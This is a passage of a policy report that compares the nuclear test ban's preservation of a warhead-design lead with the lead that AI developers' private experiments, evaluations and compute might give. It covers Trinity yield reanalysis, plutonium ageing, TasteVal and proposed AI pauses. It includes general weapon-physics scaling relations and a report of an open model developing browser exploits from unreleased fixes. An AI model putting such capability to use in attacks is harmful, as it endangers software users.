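Fogbank is therefore only partly a case of lost tacit knowledge, because retired workers could not have warned their successors about an impurity they had not noticed. The case also shows that a well-funded laboratory can recover what it has lost when it can check the result. Chemists can analyse a new batch and try again, but a designer with the wrong intuition about how a primary behaves has no comparable way to discover the mistake.

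Experts in three countries doubt that anyone can copy an old warhead exactly. The National Academy of Sciences thought it would probably be impossible to keep to all the original materials and processes. The French government's 2008 defence white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, says that France could not guarantee identical replacements without nuclear tests. Kosyakov writes that metallurgy, welding and chemistry have changed, that safety and environmental rules now forbid some old methods, and that Russia lost several production chains in the 1990s.

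According to Gusterson, Russia replaces ageing warheads with copies as close to the originals as it can make, while American engineers refurbish theirs and let the designs evolve. The Russian method needs factories in constant use, and the National Research Council found that Russia had kept its production complex active. The United States stopped making plutonium cores in quantity in 1989, so it may have better test data than Russia but less practical skill in building warheads.

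### Old films and older debris

While the warheads have been changing, American scientists have been improving the archive. High-speed cameras filmed the country's open-air tests until 1962. The roughly 10,000 films were scattered in vaults and slowly decomposing when a Livermore team led by the physicist Greg Spriggs set out to collect and scan them and take new measurements. By March 2017, when the laboratory published the first batch, the team had found about 6,500, scanned about 4,200 and reanalysed 400 to 500.

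While a fireball is still young, and for air of a given density, its size and the yield are related roughly as follows:

yield ∝ radius⁵ / time²

The calculated yield depends on the fifth power of the fireball's radius, so overestimating the radius by 5 percent makes the yield 28 percent too high (1.05⁵ = 1.28). Analysts in the 1950s measured the films by eye, one frame at a time, whereas software can now locate the edge of the fireball in every frame. Spriggs found that some published yields were wrong by 20 or even 30 percent, a serious error for anyone using them to check a simulation code.

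Los Alamos has done something similar with solid debris. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, measured the yield of the first nuclear test again, using thirteen pieces of the glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert sand. The principle dates from 1945. Chemists compare the number of plutonium atoms that split with the number left over:

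fraction split = fissions / (fissions + leftover plutonium)

Each kilogram of plutonium that splits completely releases as much energy as 18.2 kilotons of TNT. The device held about 6 kilograms, so each additional 1% of the plutonium that splits adds about 1.1 kilotons to the yield.

The hard part was counting the fissions. The best markers are radioactive forms of zirconium, which condensed out of the fireball together with the plutonium. They decayed within months into stable molybdenum, which is still in the glass. It shifts the natural mix of molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent, which instruments have been able to measure only in the past couple of decades. The new estimate of the yield is 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, compared with the previous official figure of 21 and the original estimate of 18.

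An archive can thus become more accurate long after the tests if somebody has kept the originals. But the films and the Trinity glass come from tests in 1962 or earlier, few of which used a device resembling a modern warhead, and they reveal more about what came out of the explosion than about what happened inside it. Such material is also available outside the United States. Russia has its own records of 219 tests above ground or under water, and Selby and colleagues mention that anyone can buy pieces of Trinity glass.

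### Plutonium in storage

The cores of nearly all American warheads were made between 1978 and 1989, so they are now about 37 to 48 years old. When a plutonium-239 atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and turns into uranium. Only about 0.14 percent of the atoms decay in fifty years, but each decay knocks many other atoms out of place, and the helium stays trapped in the metal. These changes might make the metal swell or respond differently when the explosive squeezes it.

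Scientists cannot wait a century to see how the plutonium in warheads ages, so they speed up the process in samples by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239, the main isotope in warheads. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 years. The JASON scientists reviewed that work and put the minimum lifetime of most types of core at more than 100 years. In 2012 Livermore reported that samples with the equivalent of 150 years of aging damage had shown no unexpected changes.

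JASON was less comfortable in 2019, when it complained that research on ageing had not had enough priority over the previous decade and urged the government to start making cores again as quickly as possible. It did not withdraw the earlier estimates. But a sample given a century's worth of radiation damage within a few years may not behave exactly like metal that ages slowly, and designers still need a weapon code to calculate how any change affects the yield. The cores will probably remain sound for decades, although nobody has confirmed this with a nuclear test of an old one.

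New cores bring a different uncertainty. In October 2024 Los Alamos completed its first core for the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles, using different machines and workers from those that made the cores exploded in Nevada. The test record therefore doesn't perfectly match either of the options designers must choose between, an old core that has aged since the tests or a new one that was made differently.

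### New missiles, old designs

Russia and China have meanwhile rebuilt much of their nuclear forces without openly conducting nuclear tests. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that Russia was replacing its Soviet missiles with a modernised mobile type and planned a version with several warheads. Russia was also building a new class of submarines. One was operational but had no missiles, because the new missile had failed several flight tests. No treaty forbids flight tests, so Russian engineers could repeat them until the missile worked. In 2019 Russia put into service the Avangard, a warhead carrier that glides and manoeuvres towards its target.

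China moved from liquid-fuelled missiles at fixed sites, which an attacker could destroy before launch, to solid-fuelled missiles on trucks and in submarines. Its arsenal has also grown quickly. The Pentagon credited China with 50 to 75 intercontinental missiles in 2010 and with about 400 in its 2024 report. It estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020. In December 2025 it put the total for the end of 2024 in the low 600s and said growth had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. China doesn't publish its own figure, so these are estimates by a rival, but independent analysts give similar numbers.

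Most of the change has been in missiles, submarines and numbers, so it does not refute the claim that a test ban limits warhead design. But Holum had offered the Senate a freeze that would hold rivals back, and the ban froze at most one component of their forces. China has roughly tripled its stockpile during the moratorium despite the American lead in design.

### What a better warhead buys

George Miller, a former director of Livermore, has written that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests" (quoted in Prager and Córdova Carrizales). He explained that tests were important, but there were never enough to cover the full range of conditions.

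A rough calculation supports him. Inspectors take apart about 22 warheads of each type every two years. If one warhead in ten had a flaw, the chance that none of the 22 had it would be 0.9²², or about 10 percent, so inspectors can be 90 percent confident of finding it. To learn as much from explosions, the United States would have had to set off 22 warheads of each type every two years. For the eight designs in service in 2002, that would mean 88 tests a year, compared with one such test a year in the last decade of testing.

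Miller's remark needs careful reading because he had co-written a 1987 Livermore report to Congress on why tests were still necessary. The two positions are compatible if tests mattered mainly because they corrected the codes and trained the people who certified the weapons. In that case, more test data gives a state better judgement to rely on, but not proof that its stockpile works.

The National Academy of Sciences found in 2002 that the formal reliability of American weapons depends entirely on the parts outside the nuclear package. The laboratories certify that the package will work every time if the firing system, the boost gas and the neutron source work. If those other parts work 95 times in 100, the weapon's formal reliability is 95 percent, and better knowledge of plutonium cannot raise it.

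However, the 100 percent figure is an expert judgement, and an undiscovered design error could affect every warhead of a type at once. The finding also assumes that the designs have been tested, and China too can expect its nuclear packages to work if it keeps to designs it has tested. The American lead may therefore be worth very little, at least for reliability.

Small differences in yield hardly matter either. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its yield, so a warhead that delivers 10 percent less than intended loses only 3.5 percent of its reach. For a hardened target such as a missile silo, analysts use a rule of thumb:

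destructive effect ∝ yield^(2/3) / (miss distance)²

Doubling the yield raises the effect by about 60 percent, while halving the miss distance quadruples it. A designer would need eight times the yield to get the same gain. Engineers can test guidance systems as often as they like.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales go further and call technical measures of reliability meaningless for nuclear weapons, because no hostile state would gamble on thousands of American warheads failing. Gusterson's colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study similarly suggested to him that belief in the weapons may matter more than whether they work. If that is right, American officials could damage deterrence more by publicly doubting their own warheads than China could by improving its designs.

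The case for a design lead is better when the subject is weight. Suppose a state has 50 missiles, each able to carry 2,100 kilograms of warheads. An attack destroys all but five of them, and the attacker can then intercept 20 warheads. The numbers are invented, except that the two weights are close to the outside estimates for China's DF-31 warhead and the American W88:

| | Warhead of 700 kg | Warhead of 350 kg |
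|---|---|---|
| Warheads per missile | 3 | 6 |
| Warheads on 50 missiles | 150 | 300 |
| Warheads on the 5 surviving missiles | 15 | 30 |
| Warheads that get through | 0 | 10 |

The state can destroy ten cities in retaliation if it has the light warhead, but cannot retaliate at all with the heavy one. A lighter warhead also leaves room for decoys, or lets a smaller missile travel further. If only nuclear tests can produce the light warhead, a ban makes a large difference to both sides.

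But the state could achieve the same result with the heavy warhead if ten missiles survived instead of five. It could build more missiles, hide them better or send them to sea, and China has done all three. The American lead then mainly makes a rival's deterrent more expensive, and it loses value as the rival grows richer. The lead would be worth more against a poorer state with few missiles and few tests, such as North Korea.

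For the United States itself, the lead works more like insurance. If a new defence or a fault made one of its warheads useless, designers could fall back on another tested design, as they did with SKUA-9, while China would have far fewer to choose from. The United States has not needed such a replacement urgently since 1992, but that is little guide to the next thirty years, and the tested designs can be worth having even if they are never needed.

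Better design also makes warheads safer. According to the National Academy of Sciences, insensitive explosive does not detonate even when it hits a solid target at 2,000 feet per second, and some cores can hold molten plutonium in a fuel fire. A state can add these features without testing only if it has already tested a suitable design. A rival without such designs must keep more dangerous warheads, which does not benefit Americans because an accidental explosion in a crisis could look like an attack.

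## Whether AI developers' experiments and evaluations give a similar advantage

Companies that build large AI models also run costly experiments and keep most of the results secret. The leading companies might therefore have the kind of advantage that Holum claimed for the United States. The researchers who have studied these experiments wrote only about AI, so the comparison with nuclear tests is this report's inference from their findings.

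### What a leading developer accumulates

A training run produces a working model from a neural network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random. Computer chips adjust the weights until the network does well on the training material. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, uses huge quantities of text and other data. Developers then train the model further on particular tasks, often in training environments, which are software that sets a task such as repairing a faulty program and scores each attempt.

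A large training run is too expensive to repeat often, so developers first try their ideas on small models and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. Warhead designers similarly ran a few tests and calculated what would happen under the conditions in between. But AI developers can check their predictions when the large run ends, while American warhead designers have not been able to check theirs with a nuclear test since 1992.

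An evaluation is a set of tasks for measuring what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers use evaluations to choose between training methods and to judge whether a model is safe to release. They keep some evaluations private, partly because a model will score higher than it otherwise would if its training data included the answers.

Over the years a leading developer builds up several kinds of assets. The nuclear counterparts in this table are loose:

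| What the developer has | Nearest counterpart in weapon design | What a rival would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of successful and failed experiments | Test records | Chips and time to repeat the experiments, or a person who knows the results |
| Private evaluations | Diagnostic instruments | People to write new tasks, and experts to attempt them |
| Training environments | None | Programmers, or AI models that can program |
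| Computing capacity | The test site and its crews | Chips, electricity and a great deal of money |
| Staff judgement | Designers' tacit knowledge | Experienced recruits, or an AI model with similar judgement |

AI developers can use their computing capacity to produce new records of experiments and evaluations. A company that lost all its files but kept its chips and researchers could rebuild much of what it knew. The American weapon laboratories could not have replaced lost test data this way, because the moratorium stopped the tests that produced it. A lead in AI could therefore rest on old data, the capacity to produce new data, or both, but the lock-in claim is about old data.

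### Why the records look valuable

The clearest sign that a developer thinks its records would help rivals is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

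A company loses almost nothing by deleting a paragraph, so this is weaker evidence than the last Chinese and French nuclear tests, which were expensive and damaged both governments' reputations. The evidence was also hard to interpret. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A rival who obtained the files might not learn much from them without the people who ran the experiments, just as a foreign laboratory would struggle to interpret American oscilloscope traces.

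METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models.

Spending on computing gives a rough idea of how much experimenting goes into a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for basic research, experiments on small and large models, and generating artificial training data.

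Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports of OpenAI's total expenses and its own estimates of what the final runs cost. It counted developers' rehearsals for a big training run as experiments. The estimate covers one company in one year, although Epoch AI has since found a similar pattern at other developers.

If about nine tenths of the computing goes into finding out what works, the answers are expensive to discover and a leader's records should be worth a lot. But a competitor who learns the answers can skip most of the search, and Epoch AI itself concludes that such a competitor could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

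The fraction is probably larger than a tenth. Some of OpenAI's experiments in 2024 were for models it had not yet released, so they were not part of the cost of the released ones. A follower would also have to produce its own artificial training data, even if it knew the recipe perfectly.

### Records or chips

Anthropic's recent acceleration offers some evidence on whether records or computing capacity matter more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the METR report as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

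Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them, since ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. When he allows for that growth in computing, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to less than half. He uses a formula by another analyst, Ryan Greenblatt:

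speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing for research^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI models. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 percent faster (2^0.55 = 1.46), and doubling computing alone makes it 37 percent faster (2^0.45 = 1.37). Doubling both doubles the speed. The exponents are one analyst's guess, although Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on this equation.

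The formula has no separate term for records of past experiments, so they can matter only by making researchers more productive, for example by sparing them an approach that has already failed. Warhead designers, by contrast, have to use records of past tests in place of experiments that nobody is allowed to run.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a lead in chips speeds up progress. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10 percent. If both countries had equally good researchers and devoted the same share of their chips to research, the United States would progress about 2.4 times as fast as China (7.2^0.45 = 2.43). This figure is only an illustration, because many companies divide these chips among themselves and use a large part of them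 to serve customers.

American export controls on advanced chips therefore come closer to the effect of a test ban than any rule about data would, because they limit a rival's capacity to experiment. Unlike the test ban, they let American companies keep experimenting, so the leader does not have to rely on old records.

### Rivals are free to experiment

The largest difference from nuclear testing is that no treaty bans companies from starting new training runs. Any company with enough money can repeat an AI experiment.

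The money required has grown so quickly that old records matter less. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for about three quarters of everything a company has ever spent on computing. A newcomer who matched that year's spending would have spent about three times as much as the leader had in all previous years combined.

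By contrast, the American test archive grew over 47 years, and no rival could reproduce most of it in one year even if testing were legal.

Only a few companies can currently afford to match spending of $10 billion a quarter. That cost protects the leading developers from most newcomers, but not from one another or from a government willing to pay it.

Theft is also more useful against an AI developer than against a nuclear power. A country that steals a warhead design still has to test what it builds, which the ban forbids, but a company can test a stolen training method the same week. If the company steals a finished model's weights, it needs only suitable chips to run the model, whereas a country with a stolen warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and skilled workers to build the weapon.

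A rival can even learn from a model without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies that sell access to their models unavoidably give customers these answers, whereas a country can store a warhead without revealing its design. The imitator gets some of the results of the leader's research without learning how they were achieved, so it may still have trouble making the next advance.

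Developers can make distillation harder. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have done so and that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result, but he offered no measurements.

### Evaluations wear out

Records of a nuclear test can stay useful for as long as warheads resemble the device that was tested, because the physics doesn't change. An AI evaluation loses its value when it saturates, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A forum post by wunan cites a report that all of Anthropic's evaluations of AI research ability were close to saturation in one of its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A rival would gain little by stealing evaluations that are this close to saturation.

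A private evaluation is also much cheaper to replace than a nuclear test. The eight research tasks in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) took about 30 hours each to design and build, or 240 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts to attempt the tasks, at an average cost of $9,123 per attempt, or about $220,000 in total if each expert made one attempt. The Arms Control Association put the cost of one fully instrumented nuclear test at several hundred million dollars, more than a thousand times as much.

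Findings about training methods also go out of date, because an approach that fails on a small model may work on a larger one or in combination with a later idea. Forecasts go out of date too. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured had doubled every 14 months up to December 2025. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 over the next nine months, but on the new trend it grew eightfold.

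Some records probably stay useful for longer. A careful note that a certain kind of data makes models worse could save a developer money for years. But a developer can check an old result whenever it has doubts, so it has less reason than a weapons laboratory to depend on old records.

### How quickly followers catch up

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones. Many companies have a reason to develop them and sell them abroad, so the first country to develop one keeps its advantage for a shorter time. He expected leads in AI to be brief if the important advances came from commerce, and longer if they came from secret military work.

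The history of the two-stage bomb fits the military half of his argument. China exploded its first in 1967, nearly fifteen years after the United States, and no test ban held it back during that time.

AI developers that follow the leaders trail them by months. In 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a personal computer matched the abilities of the best models in less than a year. StanislavKrym quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

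Epoch AI's estimate compares open-weight models, which anybody can download, with the best models of any kind, while Amodei's compares countries. But several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a reasonable guess for China's current lag is six months to a year. Amodei has spent the autumn arguing that his industry has room to slow down, which might incline him to describe the American lead as comfortable, but he has also warned against letting authoritarian states build AI first, which would incline him to describe it as narrow.

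A model that trails the best models can still be very capable. Bogaart and colleagues report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Horowitz wrote before any company spent $10 billion a quarter on computing. Commercial demand spreads knowledge of how to build a model, but it also funds data centres that few followers can match. His argument therefore applies better to methods and finished models than to computing capacity.

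### Hiring out a researcher's judgement

Staff judgement seems hardest for a rival to acquire. Weapon designers need years of practice to develop it, and Britain got American help with it only through a close alliance. In AI, however, a rival can now buy some of it. *TasteVal* is the best evidence for this, because Jaffe and Sherburn built the evaluation to separate judgement about experiments from programming skill.

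Each model acted as a researcher who could not write experimental code. It read the task and proposed an experiment in words. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, implemented every proposal on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The model then received a report on the result and designed the next experiment, continuing until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. The tasks included choosing pretraining data and protecting models against hostile prompts.

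The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, did the same tasks with the same programmer. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time a person and a model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

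If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier was 2. They tested 20 models released since 2023 and ran each task six times per model.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiplier of GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.03 |
| Multiplier of Claude Opus 5.5, the best model | 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) |
| Average cost of an expert's attempt | $9,123 |
| Average cost of an Opus 5.5 attempt | $282 |
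| Time for the best multiplier to double, before December 2025 | 14 months |
| Time for the best multiplier to double, since December 2025 | 3 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5) |
| Time for the final score to double, ignoring chip time | 14.6 months |

At a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving it out made almost no difference.

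The two doubling times in the table imply very different advantages for a developer six to twelve months ahead. If the trend continues and a follower's models are that far behind, the leader's best model needs a quarter to a sixteenth of the chip time to reach the same result, but its final results are better by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.8. A follower could therefore make up for much of its model's poorer judgement, but only if it had plenty of chips.

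There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply fully to a company's most important work. The tasks had quick, accurate scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Unlike the strongest experts, models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was real.

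Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found no component that was new to the published literature. Most of the best submissions combined known methods, but so did 72 percent of the human submissions, and no human submission contained a new component either. The evaluation gave everyone a fixed problem, so it did not measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that choice. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, only somewhat better than chance. The paper's estimate for human researchers was 77 percent.

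Even with these limits, the result counts against the idea that a leader can keep its researchers' judgement to itself. Jaffe and Sherburn paid for Opus 5.5 through the ordinary commercial interface, and a rival could do the same if Anthropic's terms and filters allowed it. But a company that reserves its newest model for its own researchers gets the efficiency gain first and can use it to build the next model sooner, so a short lead could grow. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long companies wait before selling access to their best models.

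Another part of the study comes closest to what the weapon laboratories do with their archive. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models had closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply guessing the previous score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend holds, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

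A developer with years of private results might train a model to make such predictions, much as the weapon laboratories train neural networks on finished simulations. Those results would then be a lasting asset after all, because they would save chip time on every later project. This is only a possibility, since Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether a large private archive improves the predictions. The model would also need regular correction as methods change, which a company that can still run experiments could provide.

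### What a pause would stop

A halt to AI development would make the comparison with a test ban much closer, because developers would have to rely on the experimental results they already had. Proposals differ in what they would halt. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

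Lifland suggests Plan S as one model for a deal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published it in November 2025. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations used in a training run and track AI chips to check compliance. The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

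A size limit on training runs is more like the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited explosions to 150 kilotons, than a complete ban. Under that treaty, weapon designers kept gathering data from smaller tests. AI developers would have even more scope to experiment below a limit. An explosion too small to ignite the boost gas reveals little about how a two-stage weapon performs, but no comparable threshold is known for AI. Every experiment in *TasteVal* ran on one chip, and OpenAI used about nine tenths of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs.

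That is presumably why Plan S covers research as well as large runs. But a ban on research, like India's proposed ban on weapon simulation, is hard to verify because an outsider cannot easily find out what a computer is calculating.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to get around this by having companies record every job their chips do and publish the totals. In their invented example, research into new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and serving customers takes 51 percent. They admit that the basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think extra checks could hold the error to about 6 percent.

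By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research computing from 66 to 20 percent would slow progress to about 58 percent of its former speed if labour stayed the same ((20/66)^0.45 = 0.58). If every company made the same cut, all would slow in the same proportion and the leader would remain the fastest. Limiting each company to the same number of chips would instead remove the leader's advantage in computing. The test ban resembled neither rule, because it allowed no state to test and left only the old records to distinguish them.

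### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry must slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No security incident had prompted the delay.

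Other research continued in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is probably small because the company can keep improving its methods during the six weeks and start the delayed run with better ones.

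Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The AI Futures Project estimated what each measure would do:

| Measure | What stops | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | The run, but not other research | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
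| 14-day wait for every new model | Use of the model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | The same | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland warns that the estimates for the long wait are very uncertain. They are also based on the rule starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, and it suggests that stopping the largest runs matters less than stopping companies from using their newest models for research. The reverse was true in warhead design, where designers learned the most about new two-stage weapons from the largest tests and could not replace those tests with laboratory work.

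Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders could judge better if they knew how the chips were used. Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it expects the figures to shift if companies agree to slow down.

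### Whether a pause helps the leader or the follower

Holum wanted to stop testing because he thought a halt would preserve the American lead, whereas Amodei thinks the lead allows for a slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's view: the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports export controls and bills to tighten them.

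The difference makes sense, since Lifland is mostly discussing slowdowns that China would not have joined. A side that stops for six weeks while the other continues loses an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months. A year's halt would use up all of it. Lifland accepts this and concludes that international coordination is probably necessary, because he thinks safety requires many years of slowdown. Similarly, after the last American nuclear test in 1992, China ran eight more and got its lighter warhead.

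A universal halt could have the opposite effect. If every state obeyed a limit on training runs, companies that had already trained larger models could keep selling them, and no follower could lawfully train an equal using the same methods. The existing models would give these companies an advantage like the one a nuclear state gets from its range of tested designs. However, researchers would keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a follower might eventually match the old models without breaking the limit. A state with 45 nuclear tests has no similar way to gain confidence in a warhead very different from those it has tested.

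A follower could also steal the leaders' weights or imitate their outputs during the halt, unless the agreement forbade that too. A universal pause would therefore protect a lead in AI less well than a test ban protects a lead in warhead design. The pause would protect the lead best if it lasted only a year or two and ended before better methods reached the followers.

The waiting period Amodei proposes would probably help followers more than leaders. Anthropic's version applies only when a new model advances the frontier, so a company a few months behind could use its own new model immediately while the leader waited. A wait of 60 to 90 days is a large part of the few months that separate the American companies. The safety benefit may justify the wait, but the leader would be giving up some of its lead rather than making it last.

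Chips make the outcome of a long pause harder to predict. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a pause stopped training but allowed data centre construction to continue, companies would end it with far more capacity than they had at the start. At present shares, most of that capacity would be in the United States. The Soviet Union ended the first nuclear moratorium in 1961 with a huge series of tests, and a company or government that had collected chips during a pause could likewise resume training on a large scale.
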